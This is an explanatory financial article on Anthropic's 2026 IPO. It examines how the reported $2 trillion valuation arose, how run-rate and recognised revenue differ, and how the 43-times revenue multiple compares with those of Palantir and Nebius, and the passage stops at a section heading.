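# Anthropic's expected $2 trillion IPO: the revenue multiple, the losses and whether growth justified the price

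## Where the $2 trillion figure came from

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. Three months earlier, six of its investors had told the Financial Times that they expected the listing to value the company at $2 trillion or more. A $2 trillion valuation was about 43 times the annualised revenue Anthropic had last disclosed. The company had a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025.

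Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and governance (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*). Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Some build Claude into their own software, while others use finished products such as Claude Code, which writes and edits programs, and Claude Cowork, which does office work. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, spent at least $100,000 each with Anthropic in the 12 months to September 2026, according to the prospectus (reported in Mawson, 2026, *Anthropic’s $2tn IPO bet divides analysts*). In the prospectus, Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab".

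Anthropic needs capital mostly for compute, the computing power that trains and runs its models. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than its entire revenue of about $4.6 billion. It also expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on infrastructure from six partners, and it cannot cancel most of that, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Private investors had supplied very large sums by the summer of 2026, but the stock market has more capital available. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, described the listing as a way to reach that capital and stay ahead of OpenAI and other rivals.

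### Private rounds, public offerings and market capitalisation

Until November Anthropic raised its money in private funding rounds. In such a round, a company sells new shares at a negotiated price to a limited group of investors, usually venture capital firms, large funds and business partners. The investors buy only a small part of the company, but the price implies a value for all of it.

The last big round before the listing was the Series H, which followed a Series G that closed in February. On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new cash. The pre-money valuation, which excludes it, was $900 billion. The new investors therefore bought a little under 7% of the company, and the $965 billion valuation is based on the price they paid for that stake. Fortune (2026) noted that large cloud companies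 had already committed $15 billion of the money before the round, including $5 billion from Amazon.

According to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*, Bloomberg valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, while The New York Times put them at $900 billion and $730 billion. The differences equal the money each company raised, $65 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI in its March round, so The New York Times was almost certainly quoting pre-money values.

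An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. In the United States, the company must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1, containing its accounts and a long list of risks. It may submit a draft confidentially so that the SEC can review it before competitors and the press read it. Underwriting banks gauge demand from investors, agree on a price with the company, buy the shares at a small discount and resell them. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan led this work for Anthropic.

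Market capitalisation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares counted. It is much larger than the amount an IPO raises, and headlines about the "largest IPO" can refer to either. In August, *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a possible sale of around $100 billion of shares at a value of at least $2 trillion, which would have given the public about a twentieth of the company. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite firm, held the record on both measures, having gone public in June at $1.77 trillion and initially raised $75 billion.

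### From $965 billion to $2 trillion

Anthropic's valuation was already climbing fast when the $2 trillion figure appeared. It was $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and the Series H valued the company at more than five times that. Anthropic also said in the Series H announcement that its run-rate revenue, a yearly figure inferred from recent sales, had passed $47 billion earlier in May.

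Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June, according to a report published that day, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026). Anthropic said in a short notice that it had not set the number of shares or the price. The common guess at that point was far below $2 trillion. A few days later, Fortune (2026) wrote that a valuation of $1 trillion or higher was widely expected.

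Ten weeks later, on 13 August, the Financial Times reported that six backers expected Anthropic to list in October at $2 trillion or more, according to *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* (Dina, 2026). The backers expected annualised revenue to reach $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of 2026, more than double the $47 billion disclosed in May, and reasoned that a company growing that fast deserved a high multiple of its sales. One of them argued that 30 times revenue would be a very low multiple and would make Anthropic a $3 trillion company. That valuation depends on revenue reaching the forecast $100 billion. At the disclosed $47 billion, the same multiple gives $1.4 trillion.

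The $2 trillion figure came from Anthropic's investors. Several of them told the Financial Times that the company's senior executives had not settled on a target, even in private, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO* carried the same account. Other coverage soon weakened that qualification. Edwards (2026) noted that the company had not formally fixed a valuation, but the headline, *Anthropic reportedly plans a $2 trillion IPO in October*, presented the investors' expectation as Anthropic's plan. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Investors Think It’s Worth $2 Trillion* reported that the investors had confirmed a "target valuation" and attributed the revenue forecast to the company.

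The figure gained a second source later in August, when bankers working for Anthropic told potential investors that the offering could value the company at about $2 trillion, The New York Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the conversations. This is better evidence than the backers' models because underwriters help set the price, but it is still not a target set by the company. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, avoided the question of valuation in briefings that month, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg.

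By mid-September, pre-IPO trading also put the company's estimated value above $2 trillion, according to Kitson (2026) in *Anthropic's value for IPO reaches around $2tn due to the AI boom*. Reports then began to diverge. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Valuation Reports Range From $1.5 Trillion to $2 Trillion* (2026) noted that Reuters had heard talk of about $1.5 trillion and Bloomberg of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. When Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public three days later, the price range on its cover was blank.

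The backers were wrong about the month and overestimated the valuation. The listing slipped past the November midterm elections. The final price of $83 a share was above the $70 to $78 range reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026), but it valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

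### What became known when

Reporting on the 2025 loss is confusing because two news organisations obtained documents about it five weeks apart. Bloomberg, the first of the two, published second-quarter revenue on 15 August from documents meant for prospective investors, without mentioning the annual loss. On 21 August it reported a net loss of almost $42 billion for 2025, about five times the 2024 loss, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026).

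Reuters saw the draft prospectus itself and reported on it on 28 September. Its report added that about $34 billion of the $42 billion loss was a non-cash accounting charge. Most later accounts of a leak refer to this one.

The loss figure became public in late August, not alongside the backers' forecast on 13 August. It is unclear whether the six backers knew of the loss when they spoke, but as existing shareholders they may well have seen figures that the public had not.

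| Date (2026) | What became known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Series H: $65 billion raised at $965 billion; run-rate revenue above $47 billion | Anthropic |
| 1 June | Confidential submission of the draft prospectus | Anthropic |
| 13 August | Six backers expect a listing at $2 trillion or more in October | Financial Times, via Dina |
| 21 August | Net loss of almost $42 billion for 2025 | Bloomberg, via The Philadelphia Inquirer |
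| 28 September | Contents of the draft prospectus, including the make-up of the loss | Reuters, via Dina |
| 26 October | Public prospectus, without a price | Anthropic |
| 2 and 10 November | Amendments to the prospectus | Anthropic's amended filings |
| 18 November | Offer price of $83 a share | Anthropic |
| 19 November | First day of trading on Nasdaq | Anthropic |

### Who gained from a high expected price

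Nearly everyone who put a number on Anthropic in public that summer stood to gain from a large one. The six backers held its shares. An early backer gave a still higher figure in October, reported in *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop, topping SpaceX* (Tully, 2026). Amodei owned about 2% of the company, worth roughly $19 billion at the Series H valuation and $40 billion at $2 trillion. Employees with shares also stood to gain, on a smaller scale.

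Amazon reported second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion. Its results included $53.4 billion of pretax income that came "primarily from our investments in Anthropic", as quoted in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026). Anthropic's Series H funding round took place in the same quarter. A company that holds a stake in Anthropic can report a profit when the stake's estimated value rises, without selling any shares.

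Anthropic had a plainer reason to like a high price. To raise $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation it would have to sell 5% of itself, and at $1 trillion it would have to sell 10%. Underwriters keep a discount on every share they sell, usually a percentage of the price, so their fee rises with the valuation too. (They also have to find buyers at whatever price they name, which is some restraint on them.)

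Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, whose fund holds a position in Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, told Gerut that the $2 trillion valuation was "exciting". He reasoned that if the market paid a high multiple of Anthropic's revenue, it would probably do the same for OpenAI's.

This is a reason to check which numbers shareholders repeat, though it doesn't make the forecast dishonest, and shareholders often know a company better than outsiders do. Salesforce, for example, is an early investor in Anthropic and one of its customers. On 23 July its chief executive, Marc Benioff, posted an outside estimate that put Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $74.1 billion. Bloomberg later reported $65 billion for the end of July. The estimate Benioff posted was 14% higher, though the two figures may rest on different methods.

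### What prediction markets gave

Traders on prediction markets had less to gain than the backers from talking up Anthropic's value. On Polymarket, the largest source of odds on this listing, users buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of about 60%. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that contracts on a first-day market capitalisation of $2 trillion or more traded at roughly that price in early September.

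Two months later, in early November, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* considered a $2 trillion valuation unlikely. They gave about 7% to a value between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, less than 1% to each of the two bands above that, and 66% to the band from $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. In those two months, the public had learned what the draft prospectus contained, the listing had been delayed, and Reuters had reported talk of $1.5 trillion. The odds alone don't show which of these mattered most.

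These numbers are rough. Traders had put only about $319,000 through the whole November market. In the band just above $2 trillion, a "yes" contract cost 11.1 cents and a "no" contract 96.8 cents, so those prices implied a probability between 3% and 11%. The 7% figure is the midpoint of that range, and even the top is far below 60%.

Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* follows a futures contract on Anthropic's market capitalisation after the listing. The contract gives a single expected value instead of odds, and it stood at $1.739 trillion on 18 November, a few hours before the company announced its offer price.

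## What counts as Anthropic's revenue

The $47 billion run rate that Anthropic disclosed in May is about ten times the revenue in its 2025 accounts. Both numbers can be right because they cover different periods and Anthropic's sales more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules, which for Anthropic are US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The company books it when it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer signs or pays. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, Anthropic books $100 each month and carries the rest as a liability. If a customer pays by usage, Anthropic books the fee as the customer uses the model.

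Run-rate revenue has no standard definition. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the public filing, says companies usually annualise recent revenue but sometimes annualise recent bookings (orders signed but not yet delivered). Willison (2026) described the typical method as multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, also written before the filing, complained that outsiders didn't know how Anthropic tracked its numbers.

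The prospectus settled how Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate. The company multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly a year. Each period also contains four of each day of the week, while calendar months can have four or five weekends. This makes usage easier to compare between periods, since people use the product mostly at work.

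A hypothetical company earns $100 million in usage fees over 28 days and $20 million a month from subscriptions. Its run rate is 13 × $100 million plus 12 × $20 million, or $1.54 billion. The next month, a few customers run large one-off projects, raising usage fees to $130 million and the run rate by a quarter, to $1.93 billion. Then the projects end and usage falls back. The extra $30 million in revenue raised the run rate by $390 million for one month.

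When usage keeps climbing, a run rate understates the revenue that follows. Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, in a statement that Willison quotes. It then recognised $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), so the $9 billion would have been far too low as a forecast of 2026 revenue.

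Anthropic warns that its run-rate figure comes from internal data that no outside party has verified, that it is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast, and that actual revenue may differ materially. Ehsan lists two more warnings: holidays can swing the figure, and it can include amounts from customers whom Anthropic later finds in breach of its usage policies. Anthropic also warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

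### The two series side by side

Anthropic's recognised revenue rose from about $400 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026). The first amendment to the prospectus reports revenue of $11.555 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.956 billion for the third, compared with $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025. These figures come from unaudited interim accounts and are cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Morningstar puts revenue at $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $787 million for the second quarter of 2025. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025.

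Subtraction from those totals gives approximate figures for the two missing quarters of 2025. The growth rates and the last column are calculated from the revenue figures.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about $0.37 billion | – | $1.5 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | about 110% | $3.1 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | $5.5 billion |
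| Q4 2025 | about $2.05 billion | about 48% | $8.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 130% | $18.9 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion |

The run rates come from more varied sources. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* collects the figures up to May 2026, most of which match Anthropic's own announcements. Bloomberg reported the July figure, and Ehsan calculated the September one. Anthropic published the October figure on 10 November in the second amendment to its prospectus, having left it blank in the first.

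| Date | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million |
| December 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| March 2026 | $19 billion |
| April 2026 | above $30 billion |
| May 2026 | above $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion |
| End of 2026 | $100 billion to $120 billion (the backers' expectation) |

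The $81 billion run rate is well above third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, which is $67.8 billion. Ehsan attributes the gap to the different periods the two figures cover, and the arithmetic supports that. The run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, mostly reflecting July usage, and $71 billion at the end of September, mostly reflecting September usage. The average of the two is $68 billion, almost exactly the quarter's annualised revenue. October's growth accounts for the rest of the gap.

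The run rate and revenue match less closely in the second quarter. The run rate passed $30 billion by 6 April, $47 billion during May and $65 billion by the end of July. Four times the quarter's revenue is $46.2 billion, roughly what one would expect if the run rate began the quarter a little above $30 billion and ended it below $65 billion. So the run rate doesn't seem inflated relative to the accounts. This is a rough check on rounded numbers, one of them leaked and another calculated by a journalist, but it would have revealed a large discrepancy.

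The backers' figure of $100 billion to $120 billion is also a run rate, for the end of December. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, after growing 14% that month. It would have to grow by about 11% a month to reach $100 billion and about 22% a month to reach $120 billion. If it rose steadily from $71 billion to $100 billion over the fourth quarter, Anthropic would recognise about $21 billion of revenue in that quarter and only about $55 billion in all of 2026.

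### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Part of the fall came from the larger base, since the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of a larger number. But the increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Growth was about 48% in the fourth quarter of 2025, almost the same as in the third quarter of 2026, and the next two quarters were the fastest in the table. Third-quarter growth in 2026 was also measured from an unusually high base, because second-quarter revenue exceeded expectations. Augment cites a reported company projection of $10.9 billion for that quarter, about 6% below the result.

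Lower prices are the one cause with a number attached. Anthropic says that price reductions on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may be behind this. With the $600 million added back, growth would have been 52%, which explains only about five of the 97 percentage points. (Lower prices probably also encouraged some extra usage, so the true effect may be smaller still.)

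Another explanation is that Anthropic's models did poorly for a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Claude Fable had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He used an earlier press figure of $16.8 billion for the quarter, which was close to the final one. He is well informed, but he offers no usage data to support his reading of how users felt. The explanation is still plausible, because Anthropic's customers can switch to another model quickly.

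*Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) also mentions competition from Google, OpenAI and open-source models. Its specific example is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which outperformed Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks, but Google launched that model in late October, too late to affect the third quarter. Deutscher also reports that Anthropic needed more computing capacity than it had expected during the quarter and had to buy extra at short notice. This suggests that customers weren't leaving in large numbers, though research uses computing capacity too.

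Mowshowitz also mentions others' claim that the slowdown was seasonal. Offices use less software during the summer holidays, and Anthropic warns that holidays affect its run rate. The monthly pattern fits this explanation, since the run rate grew by about 4.5% a month from the end of July to the end of September and by 14% in October. Growth also slowed in the third quarter of 2025, but it slowed further in the fourth, after the summer was over, so seasonality can't fully explain the pattern.

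The October rebound could have come from usage recovering after a seasonal summer dip or from customers warming to newer models. Mowshowitz predicted a fourth-quarter recovery for the second kind of reason, but a single month of run rate isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Usage fees, subscriptions and contracts

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of first-half revenue, roughly 80%, came from business customers who pay by usage. They pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a customer that gives Claude a larger job pays more without signing a new contract. Usage revenue can grow much faster than subscription revenue. Claude Code, launched in mid-2025, reached $1 billion of annualised revenue within six months, according to Futurum.

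This mix makes the run rate more sensitive to short-term changes in usage. If usage fees still made up 80% of the run rate in October, $81 billion would correspond to about $5 billion of usage fees in 28 days and $1.35 billion of monthly subscriptions. Each extra $100 million of usage in those four weeks would add $1.3 billion to the run rate.

Usage can also fall quickly. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers with no long-term commitments, and many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. Dina adds that many of the largest customers have no long-term contracts.

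Anthropic's accounts showed about $10.8 billion of "remaining performance obligations" at the end of June, according to Kahn. These are sales that customers have signed for and the company has not yet delivered. Anthropic had just recognised $11.6 billion in a single quarter, so its signed orders came to less than three months of sales at that pace. Signed orders are normally low for a business that charges by usage, because they exclude usage beyond a customer's minimum commitment. Still, most of the $47 billion and nearly all the growth the backers expected depended on customers choosing to keep buying.

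Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering businesses lower token prices in return for multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel and that set a fixed minimum spend. These contracts make revenue safer, but Anthropic earns less on each token. Contractual discounts were already part of the $600 million reduction in the third quarter.

### Gross and net sales through cloud companies

Some customers buy Claude directly from Anthropic, and others buy it through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, points out that the same group of companies are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales channels and rivals. How sales through these channels are accounted for can change Anthropic's revenue without changing its profit.

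Suppose a business pays $100 for Claude on a cloud company's platform, and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic could book $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (the gross method) or only the $80 it receives (the net method). It keeps $80 either way, but its reported revenue is 25% higher under the gross method.

US accounting rules determine how Anthropic books sales made through a cloud company, based on who controls the service before the customer gets it. If Anthropic is responsible for making the service work and sets the price, that points to booking the customer's full payment as revenue (gross), with the cloud company as its agent. If the cloud company buys the service from Anthropic and sells it as its own, Anthropic books only what the cloud company pays. Two AI companies with different contracts can therefore report different revenue from the same customer spending. Comparisons of their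 sales, and of valuations based on a multiple of revenue, are unreliable until both companies' sales are treated the same way.

Ehsan and EconoTimes both say Anthropic's run rate starts from customers' usage fees, which could mean either the $100 or the $80. The run rate closely matched recognised revenue in the third quarter, which suggests that Anthropic treats cloud sales the same way in both figures, but the match doesn't show which amount it counts.

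### Large customers

Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, about 12% each, which 程 calculates as roughly $552 million apiece. The draft prospectus did not name them. 程 also cites an earlier report in The Information that the two largest customers brought in about $1.2 billion when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $4 billion. That would be 30%, so the top two customers' share may already have been falling, although shares of annualised and full-year revenue are not quite comparable.

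Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Nobody has confirmed it. If they were right, the percentages understate the risk, because both products also offer models from Anthropic's competitors, and users can switch between them in a menu. Both products also compete with Claude Code.

The two customers' share of revenue in 2025 is a poor guide to their share in 2026. If they had kept spending at their 2025 rate, they would have made up only about 2.5% of revenue in the first nine months of this year. They probably spent more, as most of Anthropic's customers did, which would make their actual share higher.

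Anthropic prefers to report customer counts. In the 12 months to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Of these, more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. Rijo notes that the 11,900 include organisations and "prosumers", individuals who buy for professional use.

Having this many customers gives Anthropic some protection against losing one big buyer, but the counts only weakly limit how concentrated its revenue could be. If all 11,900 customers had spent only the minimum for their tiers, they would have supplied about $5.2 billion of Anthropic's roughly $35 billion in revenue over those 12 months. Most of the remaining $30 billion presumably came from the same customers spending above their minimums, and it could be spread among thousands of them or come mostly from a few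 dozen.

On its IPO website, Anthropic reports that revenue and the number of $100,000 customers both grew more than twelvefold in a year. The two increases are related, because existing customers who spend more can raise both. A firm that spent $15,000 one year and $135,000 the next adds one to the count without being a new customer.

### Net revenue retention of 900%

To calculate net revenue retention, a company usually takes everyone who was a customer 12 months earlier, adds up what they pay now, and divides by what they paid then. New customers don't count. A result of 100% means that increases in spending offset cuts and cancellations.

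Rijo reports that Anthropic put its figure at about 900% as of 30 September 2026, in both the October prospectus and the first amendment. On the usual definition, this means that customers from September 2025 were together spending about nine times as much a year later.

An average like this can be high even when many customers leave. Suppose three customers each paid $100 last year, and this year one pays $2,000, one pays $700 and the third has left. The total is $2,700, which is also 900% of last year's $300. The measure weights customers by spending, so the largest ones dominate it, and in 2025 two customers made up almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

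The 900% figure helps show how much of the growth came from existing customers. Third-quarter revenue was about 12.3 times that of a year earlier. If the 900% covers all customers and compares the same two quarters, customers Anthropic already had in 2025 supplied about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion, and newer ones about $4.5 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the revenue would then come from existing customers using far more of the product. A different period or a narrower group of customers would change the split, and companies differ in how they choose both.

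Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) doubted whether Anthropic's retention figure would hold up when restated under GAAP, and argued that this would depend on what the revenue consisted of. The prospectus only partly resolves this doubt. Retention is not a GAAP measure, so it doesn't have the same standing as the revenue lines, even though it appears beside the accounts.

The low starting point matters more than the definition of revenue. Anthropic recognised $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when many businesses were still trying the product out, so a ninefold rise was possible. To repeat that rise, the customers of September 2026 would have to spend about $150 billion a quarter by the autumn of 2027.

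## What a multiple of 43 times revenue means

A revenue multiple is a company's value divided by a stated measure of its yearly revenue. For Anthropic, the headline multiple is the $2 trillion that its backers expected divided by the $47 billion run rate from May, which gives 42.6, or about 43. Dina published the calculation on 13 August, the day of the Financial Times report. At that price, a buyer pays about $43 for each dollar of yearly sales, before subtracting the cost of the computing power and staff behind those sales.

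The multiple depends heavily on the revenue figure used. The table divides the same $2 trillion by each available measure and ends with the Series H round for contrast.

| Revenue measure | Revenue | Multiple at $2 trillion | Public on 13 August? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | about 435 | No |
| Recognised revenue, 12 months to September 2026 | about $35.3 billion | about 57 | No |
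| Second quarter of 2026 × 4 | $46.2 billion | about 43 | No |
| Run rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | about 43 | Yes |
| Run rate, end of July 2026 | $65 billion | about 31 | No |
| Third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $67.8 billion | about 29 | No |
| Run rate, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | about 25 | No |
| Run rate, end of 2026 (the backers' forecast) | $100 billion to $120 billion | 17 to 20 | Yes |
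| *Series H: $965 billion over the May run rate* | *$47 billion* | *20.5* | *Yes* |

The 12-month figure is the sum of four quarters. Mawson reports 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the same months, which gives about the same total.

On 13 August, the public could calculate the multiple only from the May run rate or the backers' forecast. Bloomberg reported second-quarter revenue two days later, and the July run rate after that. Few people outside the company seem to have known the 2025 revenue. ION Analytics put it at $10 billion, which gave a multiple of 200, but the accounts show less than half that revenue, which makes the multiple about 435. ION Analytics may have mistaken a run rate for a year's sales, since Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion.

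The multiple of 43 also combines figures from different dates: the $2 trillion was a price for October, while the $47 billion described business in May. The Series H multiple of 20.5 used a value and a run rate from the same month. Comparing the two multiples therefore overstates how much more investors would pay for a dollar of sales, because part of the rise comes from an out-of-date revenue figure. PitchBook's analyst Harrison Rolfes used the July run rate in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* and got roughly 31. If the multiple had stayed at 20.5, the run rate of $71 billion at the end of September would have given a value of about $1.46 trillion, close to the value at the eventual offer price.

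The multiple of 43 uses Anthropic's market value. Bankers prefer enterprise value, which is market value plus debt minus cash, because whoever buys a company also gets its cash. AllMind warned in September that its own multiples were too high because they didn't subtract Anthropic's cash. Nolan later reported that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September. Subtracting all of it would lower the multiple from 43 to 39, but the true effect is smaller because the total includes an available credit line and debt has to be added back.

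The multiple also depends on how sales through cloud companies are counted. In June PitchBook estimated that revenue might be only $25 billion to $35 billion after removing the cloud companies' cut and the business that Amazon and Google themselves bring. That would raise the multiple at $2 trillion to between 57 and 80. This range is best read as an upper limit, because PitchBook made its estimate before the prospectus was public and removed both the cut and the business.

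### Why investors use revenue, and how it relates to profit

Shareholders own a company's profits, so the usual measure of price is the price-earnings ratio, a company's value divided by its yearly profit. The ratio isn't useful when a company has a loss, and it swings widely when profit is close to zero. Anthropic had a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss in the third. Revenue is steadier and depends less on accounting choices, such as how quickly a company writes off its equipment.

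Wang writes in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* that revenue multiples are common for fast-growing software companies without steady profits. Anthropic's bankers and investors applied them to revenue two years ahead, which is less common. The company projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, two people familiar with its finances told Wang. A $2 trillion valuation is 10 to 10.5 times that revenue.

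A revenue multiple still contains an assumption about profit. Multiplying and dividing by profit shows where it sits:

value ÷ revenue = (profit ÷ revenue) × (value ÷ profit)

The revenue multiple equals the profit margin times the price-earnings ratio. This follows from the definitions and holds for any company that makes a profit.

Two hypothetical companies each have $10 billion of revenue and a value of $100 billion, so both trade at 10 times revenue. The first sells software that costs little to deliver, and it keeps 40% of its revenue, or $4 billion, as profit. Its price-earnings ratio is 25. The second spends most of its revenue on rented computers and keeps 5%, or $0.5 billion, so its price-earnings ratio is 200. At the same revenue multiple, a buyer of the second company pays eight times as much for each dollar of profit. If the second company also traded at 25 times profit, its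 revenue multiple would be 1.25.

The second company can still be worth $100 billion, but only if its profit rises about eightfold, through more sales, a better margin or both. A buyer who sees only the multiple can't tell the two companies apart.

Companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on that exchange, traded in August at an average of about 34 times past earnings and 25 times expected earnings, according to Gerut. By the same formula, a company priced at 34 times earnings and 43 times revenue would need a profit margin of 125%, which is impossible because profit from sales cannot exceed revenue. With a 30% margin, which would be good for most businesses, a revenue multiple of 43 would mean a price-earnings ratio of about 142. Buyers at $2 trillion were therefore paying mostly for revenue that Anthropic did not yet have.

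### Palantir and Nebius at 55 times revenue

The backers compared Anthropic with two listed companies: Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to governments and businesses, and Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. Both had traded at about 55 times revenue during the year, the Financial Times reported, and Dina concluded that $2 trillion for Anthropic was "not an outlier".

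Neither Dina nor PYMNTS, which carried the same comparison, says which measure of revenue the multiple of 55 uses. Both say the two companies "have traded" at that level this year, which could mean an average or a peak. Vested Finance's *Anthropic's IPO could break SpaceX's record. Should it?* restates the claim as "currently trade".

Palantir's multiple is above 50 on two measures. Wang, using LSEG data, puts it at 53 times expected 2026 revenue. *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) Posts 93% Revenue Surge* (Scott, 2026) reports the company's own forecast for the year as $8.15 billion, which at 53 times revenue makes Palantir worth roughly $430 billion. Dividing that value by four times second-quarter revenue of $1.935 billion, the method used in the table above, gives a multiple of about 56, compared with 43 for Anthropic.

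Nebius's multiple is harder to determine because its revenue is growing so quickly. 李 reports in *算力需求火爆，Nebius Q2营收同比暴增454%，AI云销售额飙升514%* that revenue rose 454% in a year to $582 million in the second quarter. If the multiple of 55 was based on that quarter's revenue times four, the implied value would be about $128 billion. That is only 43 times the $3 billion run rate that Nebius's cloud business had reached, and 14 to 18 times the $7 billion to $9 billion run rate that the company is aiming for. Since Anthropic's 43 uses a run rate, Nebius's multiple could match it or be much higher, depending on which revenue figure is used, and the published accounts of the comparison don't specify one.

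Nebius's share price also jumped 34%, as SiliconANGLE's *Nebius shares jump 34% on continued AI infrastructure demand* (2026) reported on 12 August, a day before the backers' forecast. Nebius had left its revenue guidance for the year unchanged, so its multiple of expected revenue rose by the same proportion, enough to take a company from 41 times revenue to 55.

A fairer comparison uses expected 2026 revenue for every company, as analysts do for listed ones. PitchBook's June estimate for Anthropic was $35 billion to $44 billion of recognised revenue, which gives a multiple of 45 to 57 at $2 trillion. That estimate now looks low, since Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion in the first nine months. If the run rate reaches $100 billion by December, revenue for the year will be around $55 billion and the multiple about 36. That is well below Palantir's 53 and also below the 41.6 at which both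 SpaceX and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, traded in August. The looser comparison made in August therefore got the direction of the difference right, at least for Palantir.

### Whether such different companies can be compared

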